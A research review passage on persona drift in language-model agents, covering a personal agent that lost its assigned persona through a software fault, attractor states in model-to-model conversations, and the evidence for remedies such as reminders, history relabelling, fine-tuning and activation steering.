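A sudden change of identity can come from the software around the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A timer regularly sent the agent a "heartbeat" message to make it check for tasks. After several of these messages, the agent answered its user as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could message them on Discord, the chat service they were using.

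Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona, but found no failures in 46 tests in which the persona stayed in the system prompt. The cause was a software fault that sent the persona only when a session began. When the session resumed, the model had the old conversation but only the agent software's basic system prompt, without the persona.

In the main experiment, the agent kept its persona, Paul, in all 20 sessions where every turn included the persona. When only the first turn included it, the agent lost the persona in 37 of 40 sessions. A single heartbeat was enough to cause this failure, and 15 heartbeats did not make it more likely. After a conversation with a human that referred to Paul often, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions, even without the system prompt. Restoring the prompt also restored the persona in all ten sessions that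 tested this.

A user might not notice the loss, because the agent resumed normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions after the user objected. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked apparently recovered agents who was speaking, and only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had the persona prompt. These counts use a scoring scheme that he revised after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17). The experiments cover one model and one kind of agent software. That software's default identity was Claude, so an agent that called itself Claude may have been following the only system prompt it had.

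### Models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, there is no human user to bring them back to a practical task. In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other often reached what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. More than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's positive tone, and the exaggeration builds up over many turns.

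Other models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual and symbolic stages in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the conversations and had to assign each to one of six stages leading to the bliss state. A conversation that settled into some other pattern would not have fitted this scale well.

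Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They use "attractor" to mean the region where a model's conversations with itself tend to end. Repeated runs of the same model ended in similar regions, which differed between models, even when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. When they paired different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

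Their main score for how well the regions are separated is uninformative, however. For each model $A$, it divides the average squared distance between $A$'s endpoints and those of the nearest other model $B$ by the spread $W(A)$ of $A$'s own endpoints. That average squared distance always equals

$$W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as evidence of separation, but every model had to pass that test, and four of the eight scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence.

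### Reminders and their timing

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, they had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Some reminders came at fixed times, and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting value.

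| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only when it showed signs of drift had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule, and typically led to more reminders. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder to follow it.

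The specific correction worked best. Another model compared the student's current symptoms with the original ones and wrote instructions about those that had become too weak or too strong. But that model used the same 18 items that the judges scored, so part of the 87% may come from targeting the exact items being measured. The percentage also covers only the period after the first corrections could take effect, and most of the fall from 26.6 to 18.9 came before that. The researchers treat the whole decline as drift, but some of it could be natural, since a student who moves on from the day's problems has less reason to mention symptoms.

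Ding and colleagues also found that a reminder, a single exchange of about 78 tokens, restored the assistant-like style in nearly all of their models. But the reminder included the claim that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge rewarded. On other formatting tasks, the reminder worked no better than a placebo exchange that didn't mention the persona.

### Changes to the software, the training or the activations

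Some drift arises because the software presents the conversation to the model wrongly, and reminders can't repair that. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied simulated conversations in which one model gradually echoed the other. They stored each message with its speaker's name and, before each reply, relabelled the history so that each model saw which messages were its own and which were its partner's. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, this reduced drift, and human raters no longer found any echoing. As with Paul's missing prompt, developers can fix this fault without changing the model.

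Fine-tuning could make a role more stable without constant reminders. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reward consistency with a persona and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Training costs more than a reminder and requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service.

Steering the activations also requires access to the model, and its effect may not last. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to steer three models towards a value, some through the prompt and others through activations. Meanwhile, a simulated user argued for the same value or an equally desirable rival. Steering that looked successful early on often faded or reversed after a few turns. When the user argued for the rival value, the model often ended up favouring whichever of the two it had originally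 leaned towards. No study has compared reminders, fine-tuning and steering on the same conversations, so the percentages reported for each don't show which works best.

### One character or a role filled in from context

Researchers disagree about what these remedies should preserve. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users talk to something like a character in a story, and drift means the model has started to portray a different character.

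*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) puts more weight on context. In its account, the model plays a part that need not be fully formed at the start and refines it as the conversation goes on. Ko and Geiping describe a stronger version of this view from the writer Nostalgebraist, who argues that developers never defined the Assistant coherently and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

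There is good evidence for a default character. Sarcastic and cold styles moved back towards each model's own default, and Paul became Claude rather than an arbitrary person. Lu and colleagues also found that the main directions between characters were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma as in the tuned version, which suggests that post-training builds on characters the model already knows. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base model was processing text written by the tuned one.

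Other results support the view that context shapes a model's character. The latest message largely predicted a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, and coding text from an unrelated session could change a model's style. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant but ties it there only loosely. Their conclusion is compatible with both views.

What counts as a failure depends on the view chosen. If the aim is to preserve the trained Assistant, the switch from Paul back to Claude was a return to normal, but it failed the user, who wanted Paul. An operator who assigns a role therefore has to keep supplying that role, however stable the default character is. Anthropic also asks whether longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like personas. The Assistant Axis experiments can't answer this, because Lu and colleagues tested no frontier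 models and switched off Qwen's reasoning.
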